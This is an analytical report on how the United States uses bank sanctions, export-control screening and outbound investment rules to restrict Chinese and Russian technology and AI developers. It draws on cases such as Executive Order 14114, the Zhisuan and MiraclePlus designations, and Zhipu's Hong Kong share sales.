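The rule is based on ownership rather than control. A company does not fall under it just because a blocked founder owns 20 percent and picks the whole board, though OFAC can still list the company separately. Banks have to research ownership themselves, because a payment message shows a company's name but not its shareholders. BIS paused its similar rule for the Entity List in 2025, and the suspension lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Steptoe.

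### Executive Order 14114

The main test of threatening foreign banks over technology trade began on 22 December 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14114. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) describes two grounds for penalizing a bank. One was handling a significant transaction for a party sanctioned for working in certain sectors of the Russian economy, including technology, aerospace and manufacturing. The other was providing any service involving Russia's military-industrial base, such as financing the sale of items on a Treasury list that included machine tools, materials for making semiconductors and electronic test equipment. The Treasury could close the bank's American correspondent accounts, put strict conditions on them or block the bank entirely, even if the transaction had broken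 no American law and had no connection to the United States.

The Treasury did not have to prove that the bank knew what it was financing, or even that it had been careless. Requiring proof of knowledge would have given banks a reason not to ask questions. A bank that processes a payment for machine tools may see only a trading company's name and an invoice, and the less it asks, the harder it is to prove that it knew the tools were going to a Russian arms factory. Without that requirement, a bank could protect itself only by finding out more or by leaving the business. The Treasury advised banks to question customers and get written assurances from them, but these steps did not guarantee protection.

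Many banks chose to stop handling payments involving Russia. Turkish banks halted these payments and tightened their checks the same month, according to GTR's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks*. Cleary Gottlieb cites reports that banks in China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia were also delaying or refusing payments by February 2024, and that one major Chinese bank had stopped all settlements with Russia. In June, US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that the largest Chinese banks had been trying to comply.

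*Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*, by Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, gives an early account of the order's effects. Wally Adeyemo, the Treasury's deputy secretary, said that Treasury data showed a significant decline in money moving between Russia and countries such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, and that chief executives of large banks had asked how to keep their access to the dollar. The banks' business with Russia was tiny compared with their business in dollars. Seven people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the order had also disrupted some Turkish payments for Russian oil, although it did not explicitly cover energy.

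Payments probably did slow, since Adeyemo and Reuters' seven sources all described a slowdown, but it is much less clear from these accounts how much trade was lost for good. Adeyemo gave no figures and was judging the Treasury's own policy, and a blocked payment may only delay a shipment until the buyer finds another bank.

Several signs suggest the effect was partial or temporary. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the order from about 1,200 Russian parties to more than 4,500, including the big banks Sberbank and VTB, suggesting it thought the first version was not enough. It had not yet penalised any foreign bank under the order, and a sanctions lawyer told GTR that the real test of the threat would be whether the Treasury ever carried it out. In April 2025, Allchips, a Hong Kong chip dealer under US sanctions, was exhibiting at an electronics fair in Moscow. An Allchips sales representative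 said the company accepted dollars and renminbi, through the Chinese payment service Alipay or its account at VTB, according to a New York Times analysis carried by the Deccan Herald. Alipay's owner denied that Allchips was a customer.

### Effects on other banks and on trade

When a government sanctions some of a country's banks, the others could take over their customers, and the country as a whole might lose little. Or foreign correspondent banks might decide that every bank in the country is now too risky. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago tested which of these happens, using data on which banks hold correspondent accounts with which others, by currency and country. The data cover 2021 to 2025, when American, European and British sanctions on banks increased sharply. Some banks were not sanctioned even in the hardest-hit countries, so the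 study could compare sanctioned and unsanctioned banks in the same country.

Sanctioned banks' losses were large but not total. For each currency, the table gives the share of these banks that had at least one correspondent, counting only banks that still reported any correspondent.

| Currency | Before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar | 87% | 28% |
| Euro | 85% | 22% |
| Pound | 53% | 9% |

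These percentages exclude banks that lost every correspondent, so they probably overstate the access that remained. Sanctioned banks mostly lost their connections to the large American banks at the centre of the dollar network. Those that could still pay in dollars typically needed about a third more steps between banks to reach their country's main trading partners, and each extra step adds cost, delay and another bank that may refuse the payment.

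Unsanctioned banks in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia also lost connections in dollars, euros and pounds, so they did not fill the gap left by sanctioned banks. They turned to other currencies, especially the renminbi, by more than their countries' trade with China can explain. In 2021, the dollar or the euro offered banks in Belarus the shortest route to more than 80 percent of foreign financial institutions. By 2025, the two currencies' combined share had fallen to less than half, while the renminbi's was about 20 percent, more than the dollar's alone. In emerging economies without heavy sanctions, the renminbi's share rose by only about one percentage point, so a worldwide move away from the dollar cannot explain the change.

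The study gives strong evidence of de-risking, though sanctions may not be the only cause. Belarus and Russia were involved in a war and Myanmar was in civil conflict, so correspondents might have left some banks in these countries anyway. The results also cover only connections between banks, so they do not show how much less money moved. But they imply that a developer can lose its dollar payments just because of where its bank is located.

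In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei studied trade directly, using Russian records of individual transactions. In March 2022 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, and in June it added three more, including Sberbank, the largest. In 2016 these ten banks handled about 34 percent of Russian export transactions and 18 percent of import transactions. Several Western banks also chose to leave Russia, although their governments generally did not require it. Jiao and Wei estimated the effect of their departure separately.

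| Event | Russian imports from the EU and US or wider West | Russian exports to the EU and US or wider West |
|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT exclusions | −24.2% | −18.9% |
| Second SWIFT exclusions | −36.7% | −17.3% |
| Departure of Western banks | −48.8% | −22.5% |

Banks that left voluntarily had the largest effects, perhaps because many Russian firms had used no other bank. Much of the damage came from firms that stopped trading abroad altogether. After the second exclusions, the number of Russian firms importing goods fell by 13.3 percent, while the remaining firms' trade changed much less.

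Exports to Russia from outside the West fell less. After the first exclusions, American exports to Russia fell by 53.1 percent and EU exports by 24 percent, while Chinese exports fell by 4.6 percent. Jiao and Wei found that firms reduced the damage by settling in renminbi and other non-Western currencies, and found no significant increase in barter. They also found that financial and trade sanctions reinforced each other in trade with the West. One explanation they suggest is that companies make less effort to get around an export ban when getting paid would be difficult anyway.

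For AI hardware, this suggests that cutting off dollar payments would do more to strengthen export controls on Western suppliers than to hinder a Chinese developer's purchases within China.

### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on the Chinese AI start-up Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and on four entities it linked to the start-up's financing. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, founded Zhisuan in 2023 to develop software for training AI models. At Ding's trial, prosecutors said he had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

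In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge later threw out the espionage charges and gave Ding a one-year prison sentence for the theft. Prosecutors are trying to get the espionage charges restored on appeal. The dismissal does not directly undermine the sanctions, because they are based on the theft.

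The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. The department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets on or after that date. The government had first used the act in February 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

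The other four targets are MiraclePlus, an investment firm that runs a programme for start-ups, and three of its affiliates. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, created MiraclePlus from the Chinese branch of the American start-up programme Y Combinator. Nobody disputes that Zhisuan applied to MiraclePlus's programme, but the State Department alleges that MiraclePlus also gave Zhisuan seed money in return for an ownership stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), it also says that the US government did not contact it before imposing the sanctions and that it is trying to have them lifted.

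The sanctions on MiraclePlus's funds amount to full blocking, although OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) put the five on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, for which the government chooses penalties from a menu. It chose to block all the funds' property and forbid all transactions except imports of goods. It also banned bank transfers and foreign-exchange dealings under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of the funds' equity or debt. A bank that checked only the SDN List would miss the funds. A temporary licence allows some dealings to be wound up until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

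The direct damage may be modest. OFAC's entries give two of the partnerships the alternative names "Miracle Plus RMB Fund" I and II, which suggests that they raise and invest renminbi and have little need for dollars. The start-ups they support may be hurt more. MiraclePlus has backed SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers, and the robot maker AgiBot. Both are considering listing in Hong Kong. A minority stake would not bring either company under the 50 percent rule, but American investors and banks would have to stay out of any deal in which a blocked fund sold its shares. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

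### Which AI developers and chip smugglers the United States has blocked

None of China's leading AI developers appears to be under blocking sanctions as of early December 2026. The United States has mostly used export listings against Chinese AI companies. In March 2025, for example, BIS added 80 organisations to the Entity List, including units of the server maker Inspur but not DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Blocking a large developer would hurt Americans. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, for example, so blocking it would leave its American shareholders unable to sell.

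Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat language models, is a partial exception. The United States has fully blocked it since April 2022, but did so because of the invasion of Ukraine and the bank's importance to Russian finance. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether blocking can change how a company develops AI.

The Treasury also does not appear to have blocked any network that smuggles AI chips into China. It has sanctioned chip dealers mainly for supplying Russia. One such dealer is Allchips, which sells components used in Russian cruise missiles.

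### Threatening a large Chinese bank

Some of the leverage over a Chinese developer may therefore come from threatening its bank. The argument for threatening large international banks is that they have the most to lose, since they cannot reopen under a new name as a shell company can. Adeyemo's account of executives asking how to keep access to the dollar suggests that they take the threat seriously. In 2014 BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion in American penalties for processing transactions for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban parties, and fear of similar fines led global banks to spend billions on compliance.

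Supporters can also argue that the United States has chosen targets that are too small. According to the analysis in the Deccan Herald, the United States has put more than 6,000 people and companies on its Russia sanctions list, but fewer than 30 are large firms outside Russia, and only five of those are financial firms. In its last weeks, the Biden administration sanctioned nine Chinese companies that facilitated payments with Russia, but these were mostly shell companies and small trading houses.

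Opponents argue that cutting off a major Chinese bank from dollar payments would stop a great deal of ordinary trade. American companies could not pay Chinese factories or collect payment for their own exports, and shortages could spread from electronics to medicines. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics considers large Chinese banks nearly "unsanctionable" and said that sanctioning one "could lead to global financial instability".

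This is a strong argument against closing a large bank's accounts, but a weaker one against milder measures. The Treasury could forbid the bank to use its New York accounts for certain kinds of trade, or act against a small regional bank. The European Union has already sanctioned two regional Chinese banks for handling Russian transactions. But a small bank may do little business in dollars, so it has less to fear. The banks most afraid of losing access to dollars know that cutting them off would also do the most harm to the United States. The effects of sanctions on a small bank could also spread if correspondent banks reacted as they did in Belarus or Russia, though they would have much more to lose by leaving China.

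The dispute over Iranian money shows how far Washington has been willing to go in public. In August 2026 Bessent widened the threat of secondary sanctions (Mueller, 2026, *Bessent expands threat of secondary sanctions on Iran*). The Ukrainian news agency UNN noted that he did not answer when asked whether the United States was ready to sanction Chinese banks, although China buys up to 90 percent of Iran's oil exports. Sanctions experts whom Raufoglu consulted for *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the campaign could work only if the United States acted on its threats.

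A similar threat over AI chips would need its own legal basis, because Order 14114 concerns Russia's military-industrial base. Copying the order's no-knowledge test would expose banks to sanctions even when smugglers had hidden the real buyer from them. But it would also give banks a reason to refuse lawful electronics payments, which are far more numerous than payments for smuggled chips and often look the same.

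## Using banks to detect export violations

Secondary sanctions scare banks away from a whole class of business. US export rules also give banks a narrower duty not to take part in particular sales they know are illegal. Since 2022 BIS has tried to use this duty, together with the reports banks already file on suspicious customers, to get banks to help it find restricted goods on their way to Russia and China.

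### General Prohibition 10

The duty comes from General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the export rules. It forbids anyone from financing or otherwise servicing an item covered by those rules if they know that a violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that it applies to foreign banks as well as American ones. A bank in Singapore could therefore violate it by financing a sale of servers between two Asian companies, if the servers contain chips subject to US rules.

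Executive Order 14114 let the Treasury punish a bank that did not know what it was financing. General Prohibition 10 requires knowledge, but BIS defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that a violation is highly probable. Investigators can infer this awareness if a bank consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Suppose a bank's staff notice that a customer shares an office with a company on the Entity List, and a manager tells them not to ask about it. The bank may never learn where the goods went, but BIS could use the manager's instruction as evidence of knowledge. A bank that had no warning would not be liable under General Prohibition 10, even if the goods reached a Chinese data centre.

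According to BIS, the maximum administrative penalty as of January 2025 was the greater of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. For a $20 million server order, the maximum would be $40 million.

### The guidance of 9 October 2024

*Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) recommends that banks make three kinds of checks at different times to avoid export violations.

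1. Before opening an account, and regularly afterwards, the bank compares the customer with BIS's lists, including the Entity List. It also consults public trade data on companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. Where appropriate, it checks the customer's own customers too. The bank may still serve a customer it finds on a list, but it should ask whether the customer exports items subject to US rules and, if so, have it certify that it has adequate controls.
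2. After payments have gone through, the bank reviews them for warning signs. If it finds a serious one and cannot explain it, it should do no more business with the parties involved.
3. Before making a cross-border payment that probably relates to an export, the bank screens the names and addresses against a smaller group of lists. These cover parties that BIS has barred from US exports, certain military-intelligence bodies, and the Entity List companies that BIS considers most dangerous. If there is a match, the bank holds the payment until it has established that the export is lawful.

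BIS names four warning signs that may be enough by themselves to establish knowledge:

- A customer refuses to give details of the end user, the end use or its own ownership.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A company shares an address with a party on the Entity List or the SDN List, or uses an address that BIS considers high-risk.
- Someone reroutes a payment at the last minute, so that it comes through a different country or company instead of from a country of concern.

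Checking addresses can expose a shell company that is too new to be on any list. In 2024, BIS put addresses on the Entity List for the first time, according to *Export Enforcement*, its review of that year's work. The 16 addresses, in Hong Kong and Turkey, housed hundreds of shell companies that had diverted more than $130 million of high-priority goods to Russia.

BIS does not expect banks to look for these warning signs before each payment, because it accepts that they usually lack the information. For screening, banks can use the names they already have from ordinary business rather than collect extra ones, as long as they do not deliberately avoid learning more.

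A bank can clear a warning sign by showing that the sale needs no licence or already has one. However, BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists, so the bank has to ask the customer for a copy. A smuggler who has forged an end-user certificate might also forge a licence.

### From a bank's report to an investigation

Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if they suspect that someone is using them to commit a crime, including export evasion. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark reports about Russian export evasion with a code. Their joint alert listed 22 warning signs, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*.

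In *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), FinCEN and BIS introduced a second code, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, for reporting evasion involving other countries. They told banks to look closely at AI chips and graphics processors, among other technologies. BIS can use the code to identify reports that concern exports, and its investigators can then ask the bank for invoices, contracts and other supporting records, which the bank must keep for five years.

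After a bank files a report, BIS may give it enough information to establish that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The bank then has knowledge of the violation and must stop servicing the goods, if necessary by dropping the customer. Filing a report may also draw attention to the bank's own past conduct. Paul Weiss advises a bank to consider disclosing its own possible violation to BIS if it should have known about the problem when it made the payment.

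Between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023, banks filed 333 reports with the Russia code, covering nearly $1 billion of suspicious transactions. Export Compliance Daily's *US Shares Export Control Evasion Trends Identified by Banks, Investigating Leads* (2023) describes some of them. In one case, an American maker of parts for moving fluids received transfers from Russia until October 2022 and later began receiving them from a company in Central Asia, a change the bank could notice without understanding the parts.

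BIS used some of these reports to open investigations and add companies to the Entity List. By November 2024, about 13 percent of the reports it had reviewed had contributed to an investigation, a proposed listing or other enforcement work, according to Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Asking More of Banking Export Compliance Teams, Senior Official Says*, 2024). That is a respectable rate for tips, but a report can contribute to a case without stopping a shipment.

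The reports also covered only a small part of the trade. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) cites Kyiv School of Economics figures showing that Russia imported $12.5 billion of high-priority goods in 2023, in more than a million transactions. One report can describe many payments, but 333 reports in a year cannot have covered most of those transactions.

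BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised any bank under General Prohibition 10. Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime* reported in autumn 2024 that no such case had been made public. BIS's biggest recent penalties have been against exporters. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* highlights penalties of $95 million against the chip-design software company Cadence and $252 million against the chipmaking-equipment company Applied Materials.

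Banks still face the threat of direct action by BIS. Paul Weiss thought the October 2024 guidance was the first formal sign that BIS might take such action. A year later Axelrod, by then in private practice, said the Trump administration interpreted the rule the same way as its predecessor (Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks with Global Investigations Review About Banks’ Accountability* (2025)).

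### What a bank sees

How much a bank can detect depends mostly on how the buyer pays.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the bank usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit | The buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents agreed documents | Invoice, shipping papers and perhaps the contract or an end-use certificate |
| Open-account sale | The seller ships the goods and the buyer pays later | Only the eventual transfer, unless the bank asks for more |
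| Wire transfer without trade finance | The buyer tells its bank to send money | Names, banks, amount and perhaps a short note |

Payments for smuggled technology usually involve no letter of credit, as Olivia Allison and Lloyd Meadows explain in *Decoding Sanctions*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The bank therefore sees little more than a transfer.

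A SWIFT payment message is designed to help money reach the right account. It has a space for a note, field 70, but an invoice number is enough for the seller to match the payment to an order, so neither company has a reason to describe the goods. Customs officials classify goods by Harmonised System codes, which payment messages do not use. The money may also take a different route from the goods. Allison and Meadows give the example of a payment that goes through Germany for processors shipped from the United States, supposedly to Malaysia but really to Russia.

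Letters of credit give the bank more information, but Hilgenstock and colleagues note that even these don't have to describe the goods. FinCEN and BIS warn banks about letters of credit that name the issuing bank as the recipient of the goods and come with an invoice that omits the actual user.

The US agency FinCEN has recently withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to gather identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The proposal would have identified who was paying, but banks still would not have learned what the money was for.

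### The problem of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate screen can produce more alerts than a bank can investigate. In a hypothetical example, a large bank handles 10 million payments a year, 200 of them for illegal exports. Its software catches 80 percent of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones, which produces 160 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If the bank screened only its 20,000 payments for AI servers, which include 150 of the illicit ones, the same rates would produce 120 correct alerts and about 200 false ones.

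| | All payments | AI servers only |
|---|---|---|
| Payments screened | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Illicit payments among them | 200 | 150 |
| True alerts | 160 | 120 |
| False alerts | About 100,000 | About 200 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.16% | 38% |

If each alert took half an hour to check, screening all payments would take about 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 people working full time for a year. Screening only AI-server payments would take one person about a month. With equally good software, the workload differs because one AI-server payment in 133 is illicit, compared with one in 50,000 of all payments.

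Narrowing the search means the bank misses 80 illicit payments instead of 40. The bank also has to recognise the 20,000 server payments, when most messages don't describe the goods. If smugglers disguised 100 of their 150 server payments as something else, the bank would get only 40 true alerts and still have about 200 false ones. The software might also make more mistakes with servers, since many lawful buyers use trading companies in Singapore or Malaysia. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of lawful server payments, there would be about 2,000 false alerts alongside the original 120 true ones.

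Allison and Meadows suggest narrowing the search with data that banks already have. Banks usually record each customer's industry, often with a standard code. If governments published the industry codes that correspond to restricted goods, banks could pick out the relevant customers without knowing what each payment was for. For example, some semiconductor devices have the customs code 8541.51, which corresponds to the United Nations industry codes 2610 for manufacturers and 4652 for wholesalers. A bank could then look for a new wholesaler with surprisingly high revenue. This would work less well against smugglers who register as general traders, because that group is much larger and more varied.

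### Guidance on AI chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance on preventing the diversion of AI chips, with eleven warning signs about buyers' behaviour. According to WorldECR (2025), these include placing a first order for advanced chips after controls began in October 2022, and ordering commercial quantities to a home address. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, BIS also treats a data centre's lack of adequate power and cooling as a sign that the chips may be going elsewhere.

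Morrison Foerster, a law firm, concludes from this guidance and recent prosecutions that banks should be suspicious if the company paying for the chips is not the one named on the shipping papers, or if a newly formed company starts making large payments soon after a rule changes. Prosecutors allege that one California exporter, formed 20 days after the relevant controls began, received payments from companies that were not listed as recipients of the chips.

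A bank that handles only the transfer has no shipping papers to compare with the payment. It can notice a mismatch between the two only if it finances the sale or asks for the documents. The exporter prepares the papers and can see who has paid it, so it is better placed to notice a mismatch, unless it is involved in the violation.

BIS issued separate guidance the same day on how General Prohibition 10 applies to advanced chips from China. Morrison Foerster says the guidance creates a presumption that dealings in some of these chips violate US export controls. The prohibition also covers financing, so an international bank would take a risk by lending a developer money to buy them. This makes the main substitute for American chips harder to finance, though probably not for a developer that borrows renminbi from a Chinese bank with little American business.

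FinCEN has largely left the subject to BIS. As of June 2026, its list of *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* included no alert specifically about AI chips.

### Should banks have a larger role?

Hilgenstock and colleagues, writing for Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, want governments to extend banks' anti-money-laundering duties to export controls. Money launderers and smugglers both use shell companies and long chains of intermediaries, and banks have spent two decades learning to investigate them. They did so largely because governments imposed heavy fines, whereas most exporters have faced little comparable pressure. Hilgenstock and colleagues also argue that banks in the sanctioning countries are involved in much of this trade, because companies based there sell many of the goods. Such companies produced about 40 percent of the high-priority goods that Russia imported in 2023.

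Hilgenstock and colleagues also propose giving banks more information. They would require companies to disclose more about cross-border transactions, including those sent over SWIFT, and have governments give banks clear priorities. They warn that without such changes, banks may file more reports that satisfy their supervisors but don't help catch smugglers.

The argument for using banks to detect export violations is strongest for the first sale, when a Western manufacturer or its distributor receives the money. It is weaker for resales, because the first buyer can sell the servers to another trading company for renminbi without involving a Western bank. In that case, the original payment will look like an ordinary purchase.

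In *How Export Controls Endanger the West’s Military Technology Advantage*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, Catherine Woods argues against giving banks a larger role. She thinks banks will treat the October 2024 guidance as compulsory, because examiners may ask why a bank has not followed it. But a trade compliance specialist told Global Trade Review that "bankers are not engineers", and banks rarely know the item, the end user or the end use behind a wire transfer.

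Woods expects banks to respond to the BIS guidance by dropping customers that cost more to check than they bring in. Large defence contractors would keep their accounts, but start-ups and other small technology firms might lose theirs. Woods cites a Defense Department figure that small companies make up 73 percent of the US defence industrial base. Woods wants BIS to pause the guidance and consult banks first.

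Woods gives no figures for technology firms that have lost accounts because of the guidance, so this remains a prediction. The prediction is plausible because correspondent banks have already dropped lawful customers in heavily sanctioned countries. Woods' point about technical knowledge is partly right. BIS does not ask banks to classify every item they help pay for, but a bank that finds a warning sign may have to decide whether the goods need a licence, which can require technical knowledge.

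### Would it help to check only large AI server orders?

AI servers are easier to check than most restricted goods because the orders are large and relatively few. Suppose a specialist spends ten hours checking an order and charges $200 an hour. The $2,000 cost would be 10 percent of a $20,000 order for electronic components, but only 0.01 percent of a $20 million server order. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a bank could afford to examine server orders individually.

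The specialist would also need less technical knowledge, because only a limited range of servers contains restricted chips. Many of the useful questions are commercial, such as where the servers will go, whether the site has enough power, and who will pay to use them. A bank lending money for a data centre should already have most of this information.

This answers much of Woods' objection about cost and expertise, at least for the seller's bank and for lenders. It does not help a New York correspondent bank that sees only two company names and an amount. Smugglers could also split a large order among several buyers, although they would then have more companies to explain.

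Small lawful firms would still risk losing their accounts. A new cloud company that buys $20 million of servers may look much like a smuggler's front company, with little history and a foreign investor who pays its bills. It probably also placed its first order after October 2022, because ChatGPT's release that November set off a surge in demand for AI chips. The bank earns a small fee on the payment and could face a penalty of up to $40 million, so it has good reason to refuse if in any doubt.

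BIS could give banks less reason to refuse business by confirming licences to them directly. It could also promise not to penalise a bank that has completed a defined set of checks and reported what it found. Either step would be more practical for AI servers than for electronic components, because BIS would have far fewer orders to handle.

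## Restricting investment and sales

Sanctions and bank checks interfere with how a developer spends its money. A government can also reduce how much the developer has to spend, by stopping its own citizens from investing in it or by keeping its products away from customers. The United States does both to Chinese AI companies, but its rules still let them raise money on the public stock market and sell to most private customers.

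### The outbound investment rules

The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) took effect on 2 January 2025. These rules ban some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and require investors to report others. They bind US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also report its foreign subsidiaries' deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent any that it could not legally make itself. The rules do not bind a French or Saudi fund, but an American working there may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American to make.

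For AI developers, the outcome depends on what a system is for, how much computation went into training it, and whether the developer is on certain US lists.

| Test | Investor must report the deal | Investor may not make the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁴ operations |
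| Purpose | Designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, among others; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for it |
| Lists | | The developer meets any test for reporting and is on the Entity List, the SDN List or one of several others |

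If an Nvidia H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second during training, a training run on 1,000 of them would pass the reporting threshold in about three days and the ban threshold in about 290 days.

Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to pay $30 million for 5 percent of a private developer in Shanghai. The developer's largest model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, mostly on ordinary text, and has no military or surveillance purpose.

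1. The fund is organised under US law, so the rules bind it.
2. The developer has its headquarters in China, so it counts as Chinese. Registering in Singapore would not change this while the headquarters stayed in Shanghai or Chinese owners held at least half of the company.
3. The fund is buying shares, which the rules cover. They also cover loans that convert into shares or carry a right to profits or board seats, but not ordinary loans.
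4. The training computation lies between the two thresholds, so the fund may invest but must report the deal. If the developer were on the Entity List, the same deal would be illegal.
5. No exception applies, because the shares do not trade publicly.

The fund must notify the Treasury within 30 days after completing the purchase, but it does not need prior approval. Only the developer knows exactly how much computation it used, so the fund has to ask. The Treasury treats evasive answers from the developer as a warning sign when it judges whether an investor made a reasonable inquiry.

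If the developer had already listed in Hong Kong, the fund could buy its shares there without reporting the purchase, even if the model had taken 10²⁶ operations to train and the developer were on the Entity List. The exception for publicly traded securities covers any exchange and any currency. An investor who acquires a board seat, or any other right beyond the usual protections of a minority shareholder, loses the exception.

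The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its outbound investment rule, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 7 October 2026, the Treasury announced its first penalty under the rule, against Amidi, the American parent of the start-up programme Plug and Play. Amidi had not reported that its Chinese fund put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the investment itself appears to have been legal.

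Amidi paid a $200,000 penalty, a little over half the maximum. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) puts the maximum at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the Californian fund would risk up to $60 million. The Treasury found the Noematrix deal through its own monitoring, but it has few staff for this work. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, while the Treasury requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people.

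### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

The investment rules began with an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gave them a statutory basis. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) explains that ending the programme would now effectively require Congress to agree. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the covered countries. It leaves the Treasury to set the technical limits, and the original rules remain in force until the Treasury replaces them.

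The Treasury's proposal, published on 26 October 2026, would drop the computation thresholds and the tests of purpose, and forbid Americans to invest in a company that develops any AI system. The ban would cover companies that "enhance or extend" someone else's model, for example by building software that lets it work as an agent, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). The public may comment until 7 December 2026, and the act requires final rules by mid-March 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026).

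Under the proposal, the Californian fund could not buy its stake. But the Treasury would keep the exception for publicly traded securities, so the fund could still buy $30 million of a large developer's shares in Hong Kong. The ban would therefore mainly affect start-ups and larger companies that have not yet gone public.

### Lists of Chinese military companies

Two American lists name Chinese companies with alleged military ties, but their effects differ greatly. The Defense Department keeps the 1260H list, named after the section of the law that created it. A listing damages a company's reputation but does not forbid private Americans to trade with it or invest in it. The main legal effect comes from a separate procurement law, which has barred the department from contracting with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, the department also may not buy their products through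 other suppliers.

The Treasury's list of Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies (the NS-CMIC List) bars Americans from buying or selling the publicly traded securities of the companies on it, or securities designed to give exposure to those securities. Americans may still sell goods to these companies and buy their products, and the Treasury does not freeze the companies' assets.

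| List | May Americans buy the company's publicly traded shares? | Effect on a private stake under the current investment rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1260H list (Defense Department) | Yes | None, though the proposed rules would add this list |
| NS-CMIC List (Treasury) | No | Turns a reportable deal into a banned one |
| Military End User List (BIS) | Yes | Turns a reportable deal into a banned one |
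| Entity List (BIS) | Yes | Turns a reportable deal into a banned one |

The NS-CMIC List would be the obvious way for the US government to keep American money out of a developer's public shares without freezing its assets. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the COINS Act directs the president to consider adding companies from the other three lists to the NS-CMIC List.

### Zhipu's share sales in Hong Kong

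Zhipu, a Beijing language model developer now called Z.AI, was already on the Entity List when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. It then raised about $9 billion in two further sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise $68 billion* (2026) describes the July sale, and Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* describes the September one.

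| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 19.78 million at HK$1,588 | 21.97 million at HK$714 |
| Discount to the last closing price | 13% | 10% |
| Raised from shares | About $4 billion | About $2 billion |
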